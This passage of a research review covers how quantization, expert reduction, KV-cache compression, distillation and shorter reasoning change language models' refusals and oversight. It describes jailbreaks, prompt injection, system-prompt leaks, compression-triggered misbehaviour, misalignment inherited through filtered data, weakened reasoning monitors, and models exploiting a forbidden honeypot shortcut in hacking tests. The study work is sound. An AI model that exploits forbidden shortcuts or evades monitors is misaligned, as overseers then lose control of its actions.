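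The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent at 4 bits. Its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. Compliance with other unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but this is 13 more out of 300 and could be chance. With AWQ, another 4-bit compression method, compliance with these other unsafe requests fell to 11.0%.

Earlier work had found the same inconsistency. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues' *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) found that compression could weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved trustworthiness better than coarser compression did.

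### Agents and long reasoning

An agent can recover from its mistakes, so its final score may hide an increase in errors. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models as customer service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On telecom problems, Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 66.7% of attempts at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Most of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use.

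The score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an attempt, and the agent usually recovered in time. If the limit were two, the 4-bit agent would trail by 16.7 points instead of 1.3. A company whose systems block an account after a few bad requests would therefore see a larger difference than the benchmark shows.

Quantization mostly increased how often the model made an error it was already making. Only 0.18% of the wrong calls at 4 bits were to a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. Qwen-3.6 rarely called a tool wrongly at 16 bits and did so hardly more often at 4 bits. The error rate rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task area. Gemma's problem did not appear at 8 bits.

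Other agent studies are less conclusive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on 20 tasks in which tools temporarily fail. With one prompt, the 8-bit Llama model scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit one. When Hu rescored the same runs and required correctly formatted output, the 8-bit model scored 15 points lower than the 4-bit one.

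Rounding errors could build up during long reasoning, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *ReSET* describes this as a known difficulty with 4-bit formats. But Beam's developer found that the NVFP4 version kept about 99% of the original's median benchmark score at maximum reasoning effort. This suggests that the errors don't have to build up, at least when the developer has tuned the compression carefully.

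### Pruning and removing experts

Dutta and colleagues also pruned Llama-2-13B, removing individual weights in one test and whole layers in another. As they removed more, the number of flipped answers rose steadily while accuracy on MMLU barely changed. Pruning can improve or reduce safety. Hasan and colleagues' *Pruning for Protection* (2024) reports that pruned models were more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

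Developers can also compress a sparse model, in which a small network called the router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. They can delete some experts permanently, but the model then loses those experts' abilities, and the router needs adjusting because it learned to choose from the full set. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) explains that merging similar experts keeps more of what they learned, but they can no longer be controlled separately.

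Developers can also keep all the experts but run fewer of them for each token, which takes a one-line change in common serving software. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine open models, usually keeping about two thirds of the experts the router had chosen. They used 472 harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. With a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, the share of requests answered rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE. It rose by 9.5 percentage points on OLMoE and 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B, became safer.

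An automated judge produced these figures. Human annotators who counted only clearly harmful answers found a smaller rise of 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and no significant rise on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without a jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE's overall rate did not change, so a test using only plain requests would not have revealed the problem.

The models that became less safe were mostly those that don't rescale their experts' weights when fewer experts are used. Suppose the router gives four experts the weights 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, for a total of 0.75. Dropping the last expert reduces the total to 0.65, which weakens the experts' combined contribution. Some models avoid this by rescaling the remaining weights so that they always add up to the same total. All five models that don't rescale answered significantly more harmful requests at some level of reduction. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3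 did, and its accuracy had also collapsed at that level.

Reducing the total weight alone, while keeping every expert, increased harmful answers on all three affected models. Removing experts and then restoring the total weight significantly increased them only on Qwen1.5-MoE.

This method does little to speed up a commercial service that handles many requests at once. Text generation became 15 to 28% faster with eight requests in a batch, but at most 5% faster on four of the six timed models with 128 requests, because a large batch uses almost every expert.

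### Compressing the key-value cache

Rounding the key-value cache can damage the model's record of the request while leaving the weights intact. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) lists methods reported to shrink the cache by 4 to 20 times, several with nearly unchanged accuracy, but its survey doesn't cover refusals.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and counted how many of each original model's refusals turned into compliance after compression. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The count leaves out requests that the original model answered and the compressed model refused, so the net loss of safety may be smaller.

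The models failed at very different levels of compression. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B already failed at 6 bits, but its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, so any ordinary quality check would have detected the failure.

A milder setting in real serving software also reduced Qwen's refusals. FP8 formats use 8 bits for each number, but several of them record its magnitude, which leaves fewer for fine distinctions. Qwen lost 7.1% of its refusals with one FP8 format and 30.3% with a coarser one, compared with 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit values. Beam's 8-bit version also used an FP8 cache but kept its refusal rate, so the damage depends on the model as well as the format.

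A system can delete the cache entries for some tokens instead of rounding the cache. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts with several instructions. The models stopped following some instructions long before others. In one experiment, the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) contained a task and an order not to reveal the instructions. As more of the cache was deleted, the models kept following the task but began to reveal the instructions. Several methods had deleted far more of the entries for the secrecy order than for the task.

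This is hard to prevent because the system has to choose what to delete before it knows what the user will ask. An order not to reveal the instructions, for example, may seem irrelevant for a hundred messages and then matter in the next one. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026) proved in *The risk of KV cache compression* that once a model can pick out individual tokens precisely, no compression method can beat random sampling in every case unless it uses information about future queries.

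### Why refusals can break when accuracy doesn't

One proposed cause is that refusals depend on a small part of the model, so damage there hardly affects ordinary benchmarks. The best evidence comes from experiments on expert removal. Earlier research had found a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal signals that governs whether it refuses. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that running fewer experts moved the signals along this direction towards values typical of harmless requests. Moving the signals back eliminated 97% of the increase caused at the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE. Moving them along random directions did not help.

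Xu and colleagues attribute the refusals lost under cache quantization to outliers. If one part of the cache contains very large values, the rounding grid becomes too coarse for the small values that carry the refusal signal. They tested this by giving each part its own scale. On some models, such as Gemma-2, this preserved most of the refusals that were otherwise lost. It helped less on models where the refusal signal overlaps with the outliers or spreads over many layers.

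The evidence is weaker for weight quantization. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was just as true in models that kept refusing. The refusal direction hardly changed in any of the quantized models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) likewise found that the internal signal for harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B weakened by only 4.4% at 4 bits. A quantized model may therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

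A second proposed cause is calibration data that contains no harmful requests. In the *Q-resafe* experiments, the 4-bit Llama-2 model produced by AQLM answered 18.5% of harmful requests when the ten calibration examples were ordinary conversations, and 77.4% when they showed harmful requests with harmful answers. This shows that harmful examples can make a model less safe when the compression method also trains on them, but not that the absence of harmful requests causes the safety losses seen with ordinary calibration.

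*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the goal of the calibration matters. Standard methods are designed to preserve the probabilities of all tokens equally. The new method concentrates on the tokens whose probabilities changed most during the model's later training, which includes its safety training. It preserved safety better at 4 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker can also exploit quantization by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once compressed.

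### Repairs and what they cost

Most of the tested repairs reduce capability only slightly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues run all the experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that, because refusal is usually determined at the start. On 889 new requests with the jailbreak, the repair limited the rise in harmful answers to between 0.6 and 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points when fewer experts ran throughout. Two of the three models passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of three points. The repair kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at batch sizes of 8 and 32, and gave more accurate answers to maths problems than running fewer experts throughout.

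The repair works less well when the model's decision to refuse comes later in the answer or when an attacker controls how the answer begins. Under a jailbreak that dictated the answer's first words, the compressed Ling-lite answered harmful requests more often than the original model did, by 12.5 points with the repair and 6.8 points without it.

Xu and colleagues use a small set of test prompts to find the cache's vulnerable layers, then store those at full precision or give small groups of values their own scales. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on a graphics chip. The repair recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals, slowed the model by less than 1% and typically needed up to 7% more memory. Deletion methods can reserve space for each instruction or protect chosen words. These changes reduced the leaks with little loss on the main task.

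*Q-resafe* retrains the weights that matter most for safety, using the original model's answers as the preferred ones. In one test on a 4-bit Llama-2 model, this cut the share of harmful requests answered from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours of computing time, and the score for general conversation rose from 6.4 to 7.1. But this required updating 60% of the weights. When Chen and colleagues updated only the 20% most important for safety, the model still answered 13.9% of harmful requests, which is evidence against the idea that safety depends on very few weights.

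### How far the results apply to commercial models

Larger models seem to tolerate compression better, but size doesn't guarantee safety. Dutta and colleagues generally found fewer flipped answers in larger models. In the cache experiments, Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, tolerated compression to 4 bits, but Mistral-7B did not. Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest model in that study, still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

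Most of the results that show damage come from open models with fewer than 20 billion weights, many of them one or two years old. Researchers often compressed them with standard tools and did not try to preserve refusals. A commercial developer can choose the method, calibrate it on better data and test the result before release, as Beam's developer did. Beam's results are therefore a better guide to what careful compression can achieve. However, the published safety figures are averages over all areas of harm, so they could hide a loss in one area.

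When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 points. A change of one or two points after compression may therefore not be caused by the compression.

Commercial developers rarely disclose the precision at which they run their models, and outsiders can't obtain an uncompressed copy for comparison. The precision of an open model can also differ between the companies that host it. Commercial developers could run the comparison with little computing power, since Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' full refusal test has 1,416 requests and takes minutes on a single graphics card.

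## Experiments on smaller models, distillation and shorter reasoning

Compression starts from a finished model, but a developer that wants a much smaller network usually has to train it, and training can change any part of a model's behavior. To find out what caused a change, researchers need a control, a second model trained the same way except for one difference. Some of the best-known comparisons of distilled models lack such a control.

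### How distillation works

In distillation, a large teacher model supervises the training of a smaller student. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of doing this:

1. The teacher writes answers, and the student learns to predict them one token at a time. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is −log s for each token, where s is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote.
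2. The teacher writes the answers, but the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss at each position is the sum of t × log(t/s) over the whole vocabulary, where t is the teacher's probability for a token and s is the student's.
3. The student writes the answers, and the teacher only scores them. The loss for each token is log s − log t, so training discourages tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. Researchers call this on-policy distillation.

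Whether a student model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities or to imitate its answers affects how much of the teacher's uncertainty it learns. Suppose the teacher gives "Vienna" a probability of 60% and "Prague" 40%. A student trained on the probabilities gets both numbers from a single example, while one trained on answers gets only one city per example and needs many examples to learn the split. If "Vienna" is correct and the developer removes wrong answers before training, every remaining example has "Vienna" as its answer, and the student learns to give it a probability close to 100%.

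Refusals are easily lost in distillation because they are rare in ordinary text. If one training prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a set of 15,000 prompts contains one or two refusals, and a set of maths problems contains none. Distillation can also undo any refusal training the student model has already had.

### Refusals after training on harmless text

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three open chat models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The teachers were larger models from the same families, and the training set was about 15,000 harmless instructions. The researchers then measured what share of harmful requests each student answered on two benchmarks:

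| Student and benchmark | Before | Same text, no teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

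All three students became less safe on both benchmarks. On HarmBench, training with the teacher clearly did more harm than ordinary training on the same text for Llama and, to a lesser extent, Gemma. In the other cases, the two kinds of training did about the same amount of harm.

The damage also depended on chat markup, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When the researchers left the markers out of training, Gemma answered 19.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 51.4%. However, its score for following instructions rose by only 1.3 points instead of 7.8, so distillation lost most of its benefit. The results suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters, although Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's. The distilled Llama answered 39.8% of HarmBench requests when both models used the markers, 29.8% when neither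 did, and 11 to 13% when only one did, which is about as many as before distillation.

Distillation with the markers shifted the student's refusal direction and made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart in its internal signals. Quantization barely changed that direction in Kadadekar's tests, so retraining probably damages refusals in a different way than quantization does.

Adding refusals to a model's training text can make it easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that this happened to open models trained on refusals from OpenAI's commercial o1-mini. One proposed explanation is that distillation amplified small flaws in o1-mini, on which 3.1% of jailbreaks had worked. Another is that even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals.

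When a model is trained on a reasoning model's outputs, its safety depends on the reasoning as well as the final answers. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and found that they still answered harmful requests. The written reasoning behind the safe answers often failed to identify the danger, or reached a conclusion that the answer contradicted. Removing every example with such a flaw would have left only 6.6% of the data.

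Other teachers have made students safer. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) started with a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. HarmBench attacks on this model succeeded 79.75% of the time. Safety training with examples from much larger models reduced this rate far more than training with examples the student had written itself. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), on-policy distillation from a safe teacher taught a student to refuse. Before training, the student complied with a request for tools to collect email addresses from websites. After 250 steps it apologised and then named the tools, so a developer that checked only the opening words would have stopped training too early. After 500 steps it refused without naming them.

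### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller open models, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples. The largest of them started from Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model that already had refusal training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared this student with its starting model, its teacher and OpenAI's commercial o3-mini:

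| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (start) | Distilled 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, policy violations | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Safe answers, cyberattack requests | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Safe answers, misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Successful prompt injections | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

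The distilled model did worse than Llama on every test except jailbreaks, where it did better. Its results on jailbreaks and prompt injection were close to its teacher's. On cyberattack requests it stayed closer to Llama, so it seems to have kept some of its earlier refusal training. When it did help with phishing, its attempts were more skilful than Llama's, scoring 1.96 out of 5 compared with 1.61.

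These figures show how Llama changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. DeepSeek simultaneously changed the model's knowledge and its habit of reasoning before answering, and nobody trained a control on similar examples from a safer teacher. The gap with o3-mini is even harder to interpret, because o3-mini has a different developer, different training and possibly different filters.

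*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six distilled models in Chinese and compared them with chat versions of Qwen and Llama. Accuracy at recognising risky content fell in four of the distilled models, by up to 9.8 percentage points, and rose in the other two. The share of harmful answers fell in four and rose in two. But the comparisons may be misleading for five of the models. According to *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek built those five from versions without chat training, so distillation could not have removed refusals learned in chat training.

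Only the 70B model was compared with the actual model it was trained from. Its accuracy at recognising risks in multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but the share of its answers that were harmful also fell, from 6.9% to 3.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained R1 and the six distilled models on about 50,000 more examples, which mixed safety instructions with reasoning. The models became better at recognizing risks, by 10.7 points on average, without a marked loss of reasoning ability. A developer can therefore repair some of the damage after distillation, though this was tested only on the Chinese benchmark.

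### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model may pick up unwanted traits from its teacher even when the training text is carefully filtered. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a student, a second copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls.

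van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the original experiments and repeat some of them. Cloud and colleagues had also used code and written reasoning as training data, and had passed on misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful answers. Their main experiments used OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1 models.

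They found reliable transfer only when teacher and student shared a starting model, and they gave a mathematical reason. In the simplest case, let d be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd. A student that takes one small training step to close this gap moves by a multiple of JᵀJd. Because

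d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0,

the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Some of the weights that produce the teacher's numbers may also affect its taste in animals. For a student with different starting weights, d describes a change to another network, and the argument no longer applies.

The proof covers only one step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the analysis to many steps in a small image classifier and attributes the transfer there to gradient alignment that lasts through training.

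In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, the effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher biased towards Trump. It also declined less often to name a favourite politician, down from 20 to 25% of answers. For some animals, including dogs and elephants, the preference moved away from the teacher's. A simple classifier trained to tell the biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones did hardly better than chance, so a developer could not have relied on it to filter them out.

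### When subliminal learning fails

Researchers disagree about which training methods transfer these traits. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

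In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trace the first of these results to the learning rate, the size of each training step. When they tuned it separately for every rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Full training could also pass on the trait, but it needed far more data. So Nief and colleagues were right that full training on a modest dataset offers some protection, but wrong that the effect depends on LoRA.

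Transfer also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the training prompts introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when the test prompt also introduced it as ChatGPT, but in only about 13% when the test prompt had no introduction. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. A safety test that leaves out the product's real system prompt could miss most of an inherited trait.

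Sharing the teacher's starting model makes a large difference, but it is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students. Among Pythia students with the same starting model as the teacher, 97% gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points over matched controls. For students from a second model family, OLMo, the figures were 86% and 9.6 points. Among Pythia students whose starting weights and order of training data both differed from the teacher's, only 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

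Learned skills follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model improved at counting letters after training on answers to ordinary instructions from a copy that was better at the task. In one set-up it reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 26.6% for a control student. A Nemotron model trained on the skilled Qwen model's answers scored 9.5%, no better than its control, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it the task directly.

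*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the instruction to love owls acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal signals, and that the student learns to reproduce that vector. Traits that this kind of vector couldn't induce in the model, such as a love of giraffes, did not transfer. Vectors from one model also worked less reliably in another.

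### Inherited misalignment

Askin and colleagues tested whether harmful behaviour transfers in more realistic training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B teachers to give bad answers on narrow subjects such as medicine, until 83% of the teachers' answers on those subjects were misaligned. The students started from the unmodified model, which gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the answers, an AI judge removed the misaligned ones before training.

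The students still gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time after imitation and 71.5% after matching full probabilities. The rate was 67.2% after on-policy distillation, even though the student wrote all the text itself. When the prompts were maths problems, the rates were lower, at 24.5% to 31.8%. An aligned teacher could bring misaligned students back to almost normal behaviour. The teacher's safety therefore matters even if the developer checks every training example, although few developers would knowingly choose a teacher as misaligned as these.

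Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026) found a milder effect between different base models. The researchers trained one Qwen3-32B teacher to accept risks of harm to people to meet a business goal, and another to avoid them. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 28.1% of business scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, and in 51.5% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap. With teachers based on Mistral, the effect was weaker and sometimes absent, and the students' rates of refusing harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's attitude.

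The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, Granite's gap fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect. Later safety training on pairs of better and worse answers made the students avoid harm more often, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than those taught by the original Qwen model.

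This is consistent with the finding that number lists rarely carry traits between unrelated models. Sentences can contain subtle clues to a teacher's attitude that any model could learn from, whereas number lists seem to transfer traits mainly through shared weights. The risk from shared weights is greatest when the cheaper model starts as a copy or cut-down version of the teacher, and lower when it is trained separately from random weights.

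### Model size and resistance to attacks

Larger models aren't necessarily harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested open models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They trained most of them to classify text, for example as spam or not. Their main attack used the model's weights to search for ten tokens that change its answer when added to the prompt.

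On film reviews, the attack almost always worked against the smallest Pythia model but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. These models had no safety training. The Qwen2.5 chat models did have safety training, and the larger ones consistently resisted more attacks that tried to make them answer harmful requests.

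The researchers then trained the classifiers on examples of successful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds of this training reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more computing power because each example took more computation to process. A developer that reuses its flagship's set of attack examples on a smaller model may therefore get weaker protection, but it can train the smaller model for more rounds with the same computing power.

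More rounds of training may not help against unfamiliar attacks. When the attack tokens moved from the end of the prompt to slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens moved to the start, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

The comparison depends on how much computing power the attacker uses. Success rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more. Larger models take more computing power to attack because the attacker has to run them for every attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found the same in Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, but safety did not increase in proportion to the extra computing power, and the benefit varied by type of attack.

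Howe and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, doubling the computing power used for defence did not force the attacker to double theirs. For example, if each doubling by the defender raised the computing power needed for an attack by 60%, then after ten doublings the defender would need 1,024 times as much and the attacker only about 110 times as much. Larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of defence computation, so the balance might eventually favour defenders of very large models, though cheaper models would benefit least from that trend.

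These attacks need access to the model's weights, which commercial developers keep secret. An attacker can still search for a working prompt on an open model and try it on a commercial one, but the results don't measure how often this works.

### Shorter reasoning and refusals

Lowering a model's reasoning effort saves tokens without retraining, but its effect on safety isn't simple. Jiang and colleagues controlled how much the open R1 models reasoned before answering harmful requests. They forced some answers to begin with an empty reasoning section and others with a single short thought. In a third condition, they kept the model reasoning by deleting its attempts to stop, up to ten times or until it had written 10,000 tokens.

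All three conditions made the models safer than their normal reasoning did, and the models were safest with no reasoning at all. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models refuse by default when there is no reasoning to override the refusal, while very long reasoning gives them more opportunity to identify the danger. On one benchmark, 61% of answers that followed unsafe reasoning were unsafe, compared with 4% of those that followed safe reasoning. Unsafe answers were also longer on average, but that doesn't show that length causes harm, since a refusal takes only a few words.

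Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's commercial o1 models, by contrast, generally became more resistant to attacks with more reasoning. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason about the company's safety rules, which may explain the difference. If so, lowering reasoning effort would reduce safety more in a model whose refusals depend on that reasoning than in one that refuses straight away.

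Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly by subtracting a small penalty from its reward for every token. This could remove safety checks that are rarely needed. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.00001 points. A 200-token check then lowers the reward by 0.002 points. If the check improves the result by 1 point on one training prompt in 1,000, it adds only 0.001 points on average, so training favours dropping it. The developer can prevent this by including more prompts on which the check matters. In this example, they would need to make up more than one in 500 training prompts.

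### Shorter reasoning and monitoring

Developers can also use a second model, called a monitor, to check the reasoning for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't show. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well this works, mostly on commercial models. Monitors generally inferred a model's behaviour more accurately from longer reasoning, so shortening the reasoning to save money can make misbehaviour harder to detect.

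They also compared a larger model at low effort with a smaller model at high effort. At settings where the two were about equally capable, the smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation in total. For example, if a smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens, each answer costs 60% more. A developer that chooses the smaller model because it is easier to monitor therefore pays more overall, despite the lower price per token.

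## How cheaper models score on their developers' safety tests

Most of the evidence on commercial models comes from system cards. Readers can use these to compare a cheaper variant with the flagship of its generation, or a new model with its predecessor. The two comparisons can have opposite results. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 resisted prompt injection far better than Haiku 4.5 but worse than Opus 5.5, so whether it is an improvement depends on which model the customer used before.

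System-card scores usually make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI runs most of these tests on the model alone, without the filters around it, and chooses prompts that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also estimates how often failures would happen in ordinary use. OpenAI took real conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. By this estimate, about 0.07% of Sol's answers would contain forbidden sexual content, compared with 5.2% on the hard prompts. OpenAI made the estimate only for Sol, not for the cheaper Terra and Luna.

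### The flagship and the cheaper variants of GPT-5.6

On the hard tests, OpenAI published scores for all three models. These are the shares of cases that each model handled safely:

| Test | Sol (flagship) | Terra | Luna (cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Self-harm, hard prompts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
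| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Prompt injection through search and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| Not overwriting the user's data | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Not overwriting data and also solving the task | 44% | 37% | 32% |

One reading of these results is that refusal scores vary little with price, because a developer can give every model similar refusal training, while safety that depends on competence gets worse as models get cheaper. Most of the refusal scores fit this reading. OpenAI tested eight categories of forbidden content, and Sol, the most expensive model, scored lowest in six of them, but was less than two points behind the best model each time. The gap was larger in the long conversations about self-harm, where Sol scored nine points below Terra.

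Gore is the only category where scores clearly fall with price, but the test seems to have been small. The gore scores of all seven models in OpenAI's table are multiples of 1/65, which suggests the test had 65 prompts. Sol would then have handled 46 of them safely and Luna 38. If the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The extremism scores similarly fit a set of 53 prompts, so Sol's deficit there probably amounts to a single answer.

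The overwriting test depends more on competence. A coding agent has to finish a task without destroying changes the user has made in the workspace. Luna overwrote data in 27% of attempts and Sol in 17%. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score, so OpenAI also counts how often the agent both leaves the data alone and solves the task. Luna's weaker coding explains some of the gap on that second measure. Among attempts that left the user's data intact, Luna solved the task in 44% and Sol in 53%.

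OpenAI also found that its larger models tended to make fewer factual errors in conversations where users had reported a mistake. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, scores again rose with size, from 55.7 for Luna to 57.7 for Terra and 60.5 for Sol. Even Luna scored higher than the older GPT-5.5, which got 51.8, so a customer could have switched from GPT-5.5 to the cheapest new model and got better medical answers.

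The prompt injection results fit the reading less well. Terra resisted the attacks best and Luna worst, with Sol in between. Resisting an injection takes some competence, since the model has to track which text comes from the user and which from a web page, but it also depends on how much the developer trained the model against such attacks.

Competence can also make a model less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very difficult hacking exercises that contained a honeypot, a planted shortcut that models were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 19.7% of cases and succeeded in 9.9% of cases. About half of Luna's attempts failed, compared with about one in nine of Sol's.

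### Jailbreaks in the GPT-6 generation

The idea that refusals barely follow price does worse in the next generation. OpenAI collected a fixed set of jailbreaks, which other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help:

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (flagship) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna (cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
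| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
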